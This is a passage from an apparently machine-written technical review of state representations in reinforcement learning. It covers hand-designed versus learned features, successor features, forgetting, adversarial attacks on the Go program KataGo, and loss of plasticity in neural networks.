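The planner stayed in range 24% longer, or about 1.8 more hours a day, and needed no training. It also used about 120 times as much computation per step. This hardly matters for one balloon, because a step lasts three minutes, but it would matter for a chess program.

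The planner had an advantage because its equations came from the same simulator used for the test. But a version with much simpler physics also beat the learned agent, so the advantage doesn't explain the whole result. Pasetsky and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent lost because its network was too limited or because it hadn't trained enough.

Two other results concern input design. First, the planner did better with the corrected winds above and below the balloon than with the full uncorrected forecast, even though the forecast also covered other places and times. Second, Loon's agent overtook the planner when forecast errors were about three times their usual size. Pasetsky and colleagues think this may be because the agent's inputs cap very strong winds at a maximum value, which keeps the network from receiving values it wasn't trained on.

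### Choosing features for a simulated dam

Knowing which quantities matter may not be enough to choose good features. *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klicks, Vržina and François-Lavet, 2026) tested seven sets of hand-designed features on one task, using the same learning algorithm and network for each. The agent runs a simulated dam. Each hour it can buy electricity to pump water uphill, release water to generate electricity and sell it, or wait.

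All seven sets include the water level and combine three kinds of feature:

- **Absolute features** give the price, the hour and the day of the week.
- **Relative features** compare the price with those of recent hours and days.
- **Forecast features** predict the next 24 hours, using a separate model trained on past prices.

The agents trained on Belgian prices from 2007 to 2009, and the researchers used 2010 and 2011 to choose the best version from each training run. They then tested these agents on Belgian prices from 2012 to 2025 and on 39 other European price zones. Scores are percentages of the profit that a trader who knew all future prices could make:

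| Features | Belgium, 2010–2011 | Belgium, 2012–2025 | Median of 39 other zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 78.9 | 28.8 | 5.7 |
| Relative | 26.7 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Forecast | 54.9 | 33.4 | 26.8 |
| Absolute and relative | 81.5 | 49.9 | 39.8 |
| Absolute and forecast | 84.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| Relative and forecast | 63.5 | 42.1 | 33.3 |
| All three | 85.3 | 55.6 | 47.5 |
| Hand-written rule, no learning | 49.7 | 37.4 | 29.2 |

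The hand-written rule buys when the price is low compared with the previous 34 hours and sells when it is high. It beat all three agents that had only one kind of feature, both in the later Belgian test and in the median across the other zones. An engineer choosing one kind of feature from the 2010–2011 results would have picked the absolute features, which then performed much worse when prices changed.

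Relative features fail for a reason that the ceiling argument explains. Suppose that prices in one market are 48, 50 and 52 euros, and in another 0, 50 and 100. Relative to its own average and spread, the highest price looks exactly the same in both. The dam loses energy both when it pumps and when it generates, so each unit of stored energy costs the purchase price divided by 0.8 and earns 0.9 times the selling price. In the first market, buying at 48 and selling at 52 loses

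$$\frac{48}{0.8} - 0.9 \times 52 = 60 - 46.8 = 13.2 \text{ euros}.$$

In the second market, buying at 0 and selling at 100 earns 90 euros. An agent that sees only relative prices has to treat the two markets alike.

The study therefore points to an easily forgotten part of hand design, the work of finding out which design is right. It doesn't show that designed features were better than learned ones. None of the agents received the raw price history or had a memory, so nobody knows how well an agent that learned its own summary of past prices would have done.

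### Paying for an agent that people can inspect

Designed features can also help people find out why an agent acts as it does. A concept bottleneck is a layer of a system whose entries all have a meaning that people understand, and through which all the information for a decision has to pass. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents of this kind for nine Atari games. Each agent works in stages:

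1. An extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size.
2. Functions that people wrote compute relations between the objects, such as the distance between two of them.
3. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations.
4. After training, an algorithm turns the network into a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that people can follow.

In the game Skiing, for example, the tree steered right because the player was more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

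In Pong, the tree revealed that the agent was moving its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. This worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. When the researchers hid the opponent but let it keep playing, both the readable agents and ordinary convolutional ones dropped to about the level of random play.

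Importance maps, a common way to inspect an ordinary network, show which parts of the picture most affect a decision. They had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. Delfosse and colleagues fixed the readable agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. It then played well with or without a visible opponent. It scored 17.5 in the normal game, almost the same as the 17.2 before the repair, so scores alone would not have revealed the fault.

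They describe the problem as previously unknown, but other researchers had already suspected it. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared Pong agents trained against two opponents, one that always followed the ball and one that followed it only as it approached. Agents trained against the first opponent scored better, and the researchers suspected that these agents were using its paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. The concept bottleneck made it possible to see this reliance on the paddle in a particular decision and to remove its cause.

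Inspection has a value that the break-even rule can include. If a design raises the chance of catching a fault before deployment by $q$, and the fault would cost $L$, the design is worth an additional $qL$:

$$D < nT(f-1) + N\,(c_{\text{without}} - c_{\text{with}}) + qL.$$

If a fault would cost $1 million and inspecting a hand-designed state makes people 5 percentage points more likely to catch it, the design is worth $50,000 even when it saves no computation.

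This experiment leaves out much of $D$, because the agents got their objects from the game's memory and not from the picture. Delfosse and colleagues did test agents that used a neural network instead of the tree on imperfect data, with 5% of objects missing and positions off by a few pixels. Scores fell noticeably only in Kangaroo. Detecting objects with a factory camera could produce worse errors, and building the detector would cost money. If the detector is a neural network, people also can't read how it found the objects.

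The readable agents scored higher than the convolutional ones in seven of the nine games, about the same in Freeway and lower in Boxing (69 against 90). But people had helped the readable agents by removing features they thought were irrelevant and, in some games, writing extra rewards. In Skiing, the readable agent scored −6,530 with this help and −23,004 without it, the same as the convolutional agent (higher is better).

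The designed relations also helped the trees more than the networks. Without them, the trees did worse in six games, but the networks in only one. A network can subtract one position from another to get a distance. A decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so in the catching game it would need separate branches for each column the paddle could be in. Hand-designed features are worth more when the part of the system that uses them is simple, as in Stockfish, where the network has to be tiny.

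Designed inputs alone don't make an agent readable. Stockfish's threat inputs each have a clear meaning, but a neural network combines them in ways that are hard to follow. The Pong agent was readable because both its inputs and its decision tree were easy to follow.

### Conditions that favour hand design

Scarce data makes $T$ large. KataGo gets its experience by playing against itself, which needs only computation. A physical machine also needs operating time to gather experience. Ten million hours of flight would take one balloon more than 1,100 years, so Loon couldn't have trained its agent without a simulator. When experience takes this long to collect, even a small reduction in the amount an agent needs can justify a lot of design work.

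Known structure makes $D$ small if the agent can also measure the quantities that matter. A program can compute the liberties of a Go group exactly from the board. The robot gripper's designers also knew which numbers it needed, but the real gripper often failed to grasp the box when a network had to estimate those numbers from a camera image. If a design has probability $w$ of working, its expected saving is $w$ times what it would save if it worked. With a 50% chance of working, KataGo's saving of 0.77 GPU-years would fall to about 0.39.

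A stable task makes $n$ large. Suppose that after each training run, the task has probability $p$ of changing so much that the design becomes useless. The design then serves $1/p$ runs on average, which is ten if $p$ is 0.1 and two if $p$ is 0.5. The rules of Go hardly change, but electricity markets do. The average Belgian price rose from about 51 euros in the dam's training data to 70 in the later test data, and the lowest price fell from just above zero to −500.

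When computing power is limited, decisions that need little computation are more valuable. Sometimes a deadline makes it impossible to trade computation time for engineering time. If a learned encoder can't finish before a robot has to move, the engineering time it saves doesn't help. Hand-designed inputs can also miss the deadline if they take too long to compute.

The need to check an agent makes $qL$ large, but a readable representation is only one way to meet that need. Loon put a separate safety layer around its learned network to keep the balloon within safe limits, whatever the network's output. Such a layer can prevent failures that people have anticipated. A readable agent can also reveal failures that nobody anticipated, such as a Pong player that ignores the ball.

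Engineers can also apply the rule to one feature at a time. In version 19, Stockfish removed the threat features that proved redundant and added new ones that describe pairs of pawns.

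## What happens to a representation when the task changes?

The break-even rule uses a single probability to cover every change that makes a design useless. In practice, whether a change breaks a representation depends on which part of the task is new.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose two agents have mastered the catching game. One gets the ball's height and offset from a hand-written program, while the other learned its own encoder from pictures of the board.

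| What changes | Example | Height and offset | Learned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The paddle must now avoid the ball | Still enough; the agent relearns its 45 weights | Probably still enough, since avoiding also depends on the offset |
| Dynamics | The left and right controls swap | Still enough; the agent relearns which action to take | Probably still enough |
| Appearance | Ball and background swap colours | The program can't find the ball until someone corrects it, but the agent's weights stay valid | The features may become meaningless, and the encoder has to train again |
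| Opponent | Balls that fell only in columns 2 to 4 now fall in every column | Mostly works, but 10 of the 45 weights have had no training | May misread balls in columns it never saw |

Harder versions of these changes can make both agents fail. For example, a bonus for catches in column 3 depends on the column of the catch, which both agents' representations may leave out. A representation still works only if it can extract what the new task needs from the new observations. Even then, the agent can fail because its behaviour may rely on a coincidence that held only during training.

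### Changing the reward: successor features

An action value combines where the action leads with the reward the agent gets there. When the reward changes, an agent that stored only the combined number has to relearn it everywhere. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed storing the two parts separately, for tasks where the reward changes but the dynamics don't.

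Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = \phi \cdot w$. The successor features of an action are the discounted amounts of each feature that the agent will meet if it takes that action and then follows its policy $\pi$:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi_0 + \gamma\phi_1 + \gamma^2\phi_2 + \dots\big] \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the list of features that the agent meets $t$ steps after taking the action.

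Take a fruit-picking robot at a fork, with two features, "apple here" and "pear here", and $\gamma = 0.9$. On the left it finds an apple at once and another two steps later. On the right it finds a pear at once and an apple one step later. Its successor features are

$$\psi(\text{left}) = (1 + 0.81,\; 0) = (1.81,\; 0) \qquad \psi(\text{right}) = (0.9,\; 1).$$

If only apples earn a reward, $w = (1, 0)$. Going left is worth 1.81 and going right 0.9, so the robot goes left. If pears then become worth 2, $w = (1, 2)$. Left is still worth 1.81, but right is now worth $0.9 + 2 = 2.9$, so the robot goes right. The trees haven't moved, so $\psi$ is the same. The robot only has to learn the new $w$, and picking one apple and one pear is enough for that. If a fence blocked the path on the right instead, $\psi(\text{right})$ would be wrong, and no choice of $w$ could fix it.

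Successor features also depend on the policy. Suppose there is a grove of pear trees down a side path on the left, which the robot ignored while pears were worthless. Its successor features for going left contain no pears, so it will undervalue that route. Barreto and colleagues' remedy, generalised policy improvement, is to keep successor features for several earlier policies and choose the action that looks best under any of them:

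$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

This finds the grove only if one of the earlier policies went there. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) similarly warns that uninteresting states may become interesting after a change.

Someone or something also has to choose the features. If the orchard task changes to reward only ripe fruit and no feature records ripeness, no $w$ can describe the new reward exactly. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) shows that the method still has performance guarantees for such tasks. It also shows that the rewards of earlier tasks can serve as the features, so a designer doesn't have to invent them.

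### A maze whose goal moves

*Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, November 2026) tested what successor features can do with a very good set of features. The agents moved around a walled maze with 84 free cells and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The goal stayed in one place for 250,000 steps and in a second place for another 250,000, and then this sequence was repeated. Each agent ran five times.

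The features are eigenvectors, the same kind of pattern that self-predictive training tends to find. The researchers computed them for a walker that moves at random, as patterns over pairs of a cell and an action. If a step multiplies pattern $\phi_i$ by $\lambda_i$, the sum over all future steps is a geometric series:

$$\psi_i = \phi_i\,(1 + \gamma\lambda_i + \gamma^2\lambda_i^2 + \dots) = \frac{\phi_i}{1 - \gamma\lambda_i}$$

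With $\gamma = 0.99$, a slowly fading pattern with $\lambda = 0.9$ grows by a factor of about 9.2, and one with $\lambda = 0.5$ by about 2. The agent therefore doesn't need to learn $\psi$, and a new goal changes only $w$.

The comparison included two agents of this kind, called Spectral-SF, along with DQN and SimpleSF, which learns its features and successor features with a neural network:

| Agent | What it observes | What it learns during the run | When the goal moves |
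|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | picture of the maze | all its weights | loses most of its return |
| SimpleSF | picture of the maze | encoder, successor features and $w$ | loses most of its return |
| Offline Spectral-SF | picture, through a frozen encoder | $w$ | dips briefly, then returns to near the maximum |
| Online Spectral-SF | the number of the cell it is in | a map of the maze and $w$ | dips briefly, then returns to near the maximum |

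The agents started with unequal information. The online agent knew which cell it was in, while DQN and SimpleSF had to work that out from pixels. The offline agent saw the same pixels, but its encoder had already trained on pictures of every cell, with the correct features as targets. Those features came from a random walk of a million steps, as long as the whole experiment. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues say the comparison should be read as a bound, not a head-to-head result. SimpleSF also updated its reward weights only once every 16 steps, with a step size 300 times smaller than the Spectral-SF agents used, which must have slowed its recovery.

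The experiment shows how well an agent can adapt once it has the right representation, but not how it could get one from pixels. The features also describe a random walker, which is a problem when some places are dangerous. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues give the example of a mouse whose only route to a piece of cheese is a narrow corridor with walls of lava. A random walker in the corridor will probably step into the lava, so the corridor gets a negative value and the mouse never enters it. They removed the lava from their maze for this reason. They also didn't test moving the walls, which would make the features out of date.

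### When the dynamics keep changing

Chua, Precup and Richards (May 2026) studied that harder case in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, with gradual changes that never stop. In one environment, an agent with a first-person camera crosses four rooms on a slippery floor. The floor sometimes replaces the agent's action with another, and the probability of this rises and falls in a noisy wave. In the other environment, simulated bodies learn to walk or run while their mass changes every ten episodes. The agent gets no signal that anything has changed, and both the features and the successor features have to adapt.

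Chua and colleagues started from SimpleSF and gave it several copies of the weights that compute the successor features. Only the first copy learns from experience. After each update, every copy $u_k$ moves towards its neighbours in the chain:

$$u_k \leftarrow (1 - a_k - b_k)\,u_k + a_k\,u_{k-1} + b_k\,u_{k+1}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ get smaller along the chain, so later copies change more slowly. Suppose two copies of one weight both start at 0, and a slippery spell pushes the first to 1. In one step, the first might move a tenth of the way back, to 0.9, while the second moves a hundredth of the way forward, to 0.01. The second copy pulls the first back to its old value if the spell is short, but slowly follows the first if the spell lasts.

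The researchers compared this chain of successor features with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier, and with two methods that refresh part of the network. One reset the last layer halfway through training, and the other kept replacing the least-used units. The chain and EWC, which both protect old knowledge, beat the two refreshing methods, and the chain did best overall. It also beat much larger networks without a chain. Its advantage depended on how much the world changed, and a chain of ordinary action values did better when body mass varied by only a quarter of the most the simulator could tolerate.

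Resets are a treatment for loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn. Chua and colleagues measured only performance, so their results don't show whether this decline occurred. In practice, the chain can also become unstable with Adam, a very common training algorithm.

### Forgetting and drift

Training an agent on a second task can destroy what it learned on the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even in a network with two weights. Suppose the network's output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights start at 0. In task A, the correct output for the input $(1, 1)$ is 1, and training moves both weights to 0.5. In task B, the correct output for the input $(0, 1)$ is −1. Training now changes only $w_2$, which falls to −1. On task A, the network then outputs $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ instead of 1.

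The weights $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$ would solve both tasks, so the network had enough capacity. It forgot because it stopped seeing examples of task A. Agents that store old experience and keep training on it should therefore forget more slowly. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this with simulated cars that trained on perpendicular parking for 500,000 steps, then on diagonal parking. PPO, which trains only on recent experience, quickly got much worse at perpendicular parking, and so did Drama, an agent with a world model. SAC, which trains on a large store of past experience, kept its ability for as long as the store held enough samples of the old task.

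A related change, representation drift, happens when the encoder starts to describe the same observation with different numbers. Drift doesn't have to cause forgetting. If two features swap places and the weights that read them swap too, the output stays the same. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) tracked how networks represented a fixed set of inputs while they learned a series of image or cognitive tasks. The details drifted, but the coarse grouping of images into classes persisted. Forcing a network to keep an old representation reduced drift but made the network worse at learning later tasks.

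Drift in a representation does harm when another part of the system still relies on the old feature values. In a robot study, *Learning New Tasks via Reusable Skills* (2026), features for old tasks drifted 1.4 to 6.9 times as far under plain sequential training as under a method that builds new behaviour from reusable skills. The reusable-skills method also kept the robot's movements in old tasks closer to the originals.

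Lillo and Cheney (April 2026) encountered this problem when reusing a library of old behaviours in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*. Their system, TeLAPA, learns five small grid-world tasks in sequence, then returns to them. After each task, it makes slightly altered copies of the successful policy and keeps about 256 that still work but behave differently from one another. For a new task, it picks varied candidates from the whole library, tries each one briefly, and continues training the one that adapts best.

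To judge how different two policies are, TeLAPA uses a separate encoder that turns recordings of behaviour into points in a space. As that encoder learns from new tasks, the stored points go out of date, like addresses after a city renumbers its streets. TeLAPA limits the movement by training the encoder to place some reference recordings where it placed them before, and then recomputes the position of every stored policy. Over 20 runs, Lillo and Cheney compared it with simpler methods:

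| Method | Average success rate | Steps to regain competence (millions) | Change on tasks already learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeLAPA | 0.71 | 3.35 | −0.63 |
| TeLAPA without updates to the encoder | 0.51 | 5.59 | −0.70 |
| Continue training one policy | 0.59 | 6.55 | −0.70 |
| EWC | 0.49 | 5.58 | −0.02 |
| Store one policy per task | 0.53 | 5.49 | 0.01 |

The last column gives the relative change in performance on tasks the agent had mastered, so 0 means no forgetting. TeLAPA forgot nearly as much as a single policy that kept training, but it learned more tasks and recovered faster. The recovery times varied a lot, and the uncertainty ranges of TeLAPA and the one-policy library overlap. A further analysis supports keeping several policies. In 35.5% of transfers between two tasks, the policy that was best on the old task was not the best starting point for the new one, even among policies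 that were nearly as good on the old task. TeLAPA took about 30% more training time than a single policy, and its memory use peaked at 53 gigabytes.

### Atari games with small changes

Agents can also fail without learning anything new, when the game differs slightly from the one they trained on. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, edited the memory of Atari games while they ran, which let them recolour cars, remove enemies or change how an opponent moves. They trained PPO agents on 10 million frames of the original games and compared them with people who had also practised the originals:

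| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | PPO trained on the altered game | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
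| Boxing: only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

In Pong, performance dropped because the agent relied on the opponent's paddle, as the readable agents had revealed. In most of the games, PPO did well again after training on the altered version, so the altered games were not too hard for its network. Kangaroo was an exception, because the agent had never learned to reach the end of the level and scored nothing once the enemies were gone.

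Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the test to several well-known agents, each trained for 200 million frames. Some changes were tiny, such as moving the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one to three pixels. Others made the game easier, such as stopping all the traffic in Freeway. The comparison with people covered one change in each of 15 games. The strongest agent, IMPALA, lost more than half its score in 10 of these games, and the other agents did worse. People improved in 13. The researchers chose these 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so the result shows that such failures exist and are easy to find, but not how common they are across all possible changes. The agents also did not practise the altered games before the test.

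The researchers also tested agents whose input was a list of objects instead of pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance. The readable decision-tree agents held up best, with losses below 30% in nine of the 15 games. A list of objects protects an agent from irrelevant visual details, but an agent that relied on the opponent's paddle in pixels can rely on it just as easily in a list.

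### A Go program meets an unusual opponent

A new opponent can produce Go positions that a program has hardly ever seen, even though the rules and the look of the board stay the same. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network during its own search. The attack used about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

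The resulting program loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of its games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to beat the best human players. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The program lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

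A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, normally a hopeless handicap. Other people then used the trick to beat several other leading Go programs.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network learned a faulty way of counting a group's liberties. A convolutional network passes information from each point to its neighbours, so it can count liberties by passing a running total along the stones. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round and count the same liberties twice. Large rings matter so rarely in ordinary games that the mistake would barely affect the network's training loss. KataGo's hand-designed inputs mark only groups with one, two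 or three liberties, so they would reveal the danger late.

KataGo's developers began to start a small share of its practice games from positions with rings, and the attack stopped working. Further training of the attacker brought its win rate back up to 47% against KataGo at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three defences:

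- **More practice with rings.** They attacked a later KataGo that had practised such positions for much longer. An attacker that built a bigger ring won 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.
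- **A different architecture.** They replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Ring attacks beat that too.

The third result suggests that convolution alone isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots. They observe that the differences between rings look trivial to people, but the network's learned representation doesn't transfer smoothly from one ring to another.

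A designer could give the network an exact count of every group's liberties, but none of the three defences did. Such inputs can't guarantee good play. Another attacker won 91% of games by getting KataGo to give away two stones and then need a recapture that the repetition rules forbid. KataGo made this mistake even though it has an input that marks moves forbidden by those rules.

### An agent that decides what to keep

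All these agents carry their representations from one task to the next, but few choose what to carry. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, September 2026) makes that choice the main problem. In its agent, a Curator proposes concepts and maintains a library of them, and an Actor uses the concepts to plan and act.

In a simulated experiment, agents had to discover which properties of some flasks affected which others. They could observe the properties coarsely, at medium detail or finely, but finer observations were noisier. Agents that chose the level of detail by how much it helped them reach goals scored 0.70 out of 1 for recovering the true causes in new tasks. Those that chose the most informative level scored 0.43, and those that chose at random scored 0.38. The best level also depended on the amount of data. When coarse observations were the most reliable, agents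 with 1,000 trials still mostly chose fine ones because they could average out the noise. Agents with only 20 trials chose coarse ones more than half the time.

In the main experiment, a language model invents the concepts, such as a rule for fetching a key and then moving on. The Curator gives each candidate $\sigma$ a score:

$$V(\sigma) = q \sum_{g} \big[\,p(g \mid M + \sigma) - p(g \mid M)\,\big] - \lambda c$$

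Here $q$ estimates whether the concept is valid, $M$ is the agent's current model of the task, and $p$ is how often the Actor reaches test goal $g$ with that model. The penalty for storing the concept is $c$, with weight $\lambda$. Suppose $q = 0.9$ and the weighted penalty is 0.3. A general rule that raises success on two goals by 0.8 and 0.5 scores $0.9 \times 1.3 - 0.3 = 0.87$, so the agent keeps it. A rule that raises success on a single goal by 0.3 scores −0.03, so the agent drops it. In the actual system, the Curator kept a rule for walking to an object to pick it up and dropped one for picking up an object at position (4, 2), although both worked.

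Dai and colleagues tested the agent in BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with instructions, and in a game modelled on Zelda. To isolate the effect of choosing, they also built a "Hoarder", which gets its concepts in the same way but keeps every one that works reliably. These are the average success rates over three runs:

| Agent | BabyAI: next task | BabyAI: earlier tasks | BabyAI: new tasks | Zelda: next task | Zelda: earlier tasks | Zelda: new tasks |
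|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curator | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Hoarder | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| PPO | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The Hoarder's low scores suggest that a large store of concepts can hinder an agent even if each one is reliable, perhaps because the agent has to plan with all of them. The Curator also did better on earlier and new tasks than WorldCoder, an agent that writes a program to model each environment and never discards old code. WorldCoder did better on the next task in Zelda, however. In BabyAI, the Curator's final library was less than half the size of WorldCoder's.

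The success rates are modest, and the tests cover only two kinds of grid world. The agent also doesn't learn from scratch, because its concepts come from a language model trained on human text. Every agent succeeded less than 15% of the time on one new BabyAI task, which required placing one object next to another and a third next to a fourth. Every goal that the language model had suggested for testing concepts involved a single object or the agent itself, so the tests couldn't show that the concept "next to" was useful. The Curator can recognise a valuable concept only if its test goals resemble later tasks, and a human designer who picks features in advance also has to anticipate those tasks.

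## Why do agents lose the ability to learn new representations, and what prevents it?

An agent that chooses which concepts to keep still has to learn the ones it adds, and an agent that recovers from a change by further training has to learn as well late in its life as it did at the start. Standard neural networks often get worse at learning as training continues, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Unlike forgetting, it makes the network slower to gain new abilities or unable to gain them.

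Agents that train their encoder and behaviour together risk losing the ability to learn new representations even if their environment never changes. As an agent improves, it reaches new situations and predicts higher returns, so both its training data and its targets keep shifting.

### Thousands of image tasks and an ant on a slippery floor

Most later work starts from the experiments in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which trained a network on a long series of tasks made from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network had to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 classes give 499,500 possible pairs, so the series could continue for thousands of tasks without getting harder. The network trained on 1,200 images per task, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on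 200 others. At each switch between tasks, the researchers reset the output layer and left the other weights unchanged.

The networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, accuracy had dropped sharply at all of the step sizes shown, to below or only slightly above that of a linear model. A linear model has no hidden layers, so by then the learned features provided almost no benefit.

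In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned five classes of images, then ten, and so on up to 100. It was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes until it had 40 classes, but its accuracy was 5% lower at 100 classes. Earlier training can therefore improve accuracy for a long time before it begins to reduce it.

The reinforcement learning test used a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints, trained with PPO to walk forwards. Every 2 million steps, the friction between its feet and the floor changed to a random value between 0.02 and 2. PPO did well until the first change and got worse with each later change. Even when the friction stayed constant, its reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Studies with these robots typically stop at 3 million steps, before the collapse appears.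 Dohare and colleagues blame forgetting as well as loss of plasticity, since the agent first lost a good way of walking and then couldn't relearn one.

### What goes wrong inside the network

**Inactive units.** Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0,\ 0.5x - 0.6)$ from a pixel $x$ between 0 and 1. Its output and gradient are zero for every image, so training never changes its weights again. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a series of tasks using images of handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a new way for each task. After 800 tasks, up to 25% of the units were inactive.

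*Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) explains why changes of task have this effect. While the network learns one task, its output weights adapt to that task's labels. When the labels change, its confident answers become wrong, and training reduces that confidence partly by lowering the inputs to the units that produced those answers. Each change of task lowers these inputs again. In a network that learned random labels, subtracting the average input at every layer blocked one of the ways training lowers them. Accuracy was still about 99% after 50 tasks but averaged 63% over the last 20 of 200 tasks. When the bias, a constant that each unit adds to its input, was also restrained, accuracy stayed at 99%.

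They then changed only the derivative that training passes through the units, leaving the network's outputs the same. Restoring the derivative from early in training raised accuracy on the next task by 21 to 76 points, strong evidence that the lost derivative was a cause and not just a symptom. But the remedy doesn't always work with real labels. On one sequence of real image classes, the network with both routes blocked did 6 to 12 points worse than the unmodified one.

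Weights tend to grow during long training, and large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. For example, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(100a^2 + b^2)$, a step size of 0.01 brings $a$ to zero in one update but shrinks $b$ by only 1%, so $b$ needs about 230 updates to fall by 90%. A step size above 0.02 would make $a$ grow without limit.

**Fewer independent features.** Dohare and colleagues measured how many directions a layer really uses by its effective rank:

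$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the layer's activity in direction $k$. Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Such a representation may be enough for the current task, but it gives the agent little to use in learning the next task.

**An optimiser tuned to the past.** The training algorithm Adam multiplies the step size by $m/\sqrt{v}$, where $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $v$ a running average of its square:

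$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2$$

If the gradient $g$ stays at 0.01, the ratio is 1. If a new task raises $g$ to 1, $m$ adapts much faster than $v$, and after 12 updates the ratio is about 6.6. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) shows that such oversized updates can severely damage a small network. If both averages use the same rate, $m^2$ can't exceed $v$, so the ratio never rises above 1. Setting both rates to 0.99 made the ant's decline less severe but didn't prevent it.

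Large targets can make it harder for an agent to learn new ones. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step, with $\gamma = 0.99$, has a value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so its targets climb from about 0 to 100 as it learns, although the differences between actions may stay small. To isolate the effect of target size, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, trained networks on random targets plus a constant. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned new targets, even though the targets had stayed fixed during the first task. The constant had come to dominate the networks' features.

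Lyle and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms work independently, so fixing one can leave the others in place.

### Replacing little-used units

Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, builds the idea of generate and test into ordinary training. After each normal update, it does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It updates a usefulness score for each unit, $u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$, where $h$ is the unit's output and $w_k$ are its outgoing weights.
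2. It finds the mature units, those that have existed for more than a set number of updates.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of the number of mature units to a running count.
4. When the count passes 1, it replaces the mature unit with the lowest score and subtracts 1 from the count.
5. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, and its age and score start again from zero.

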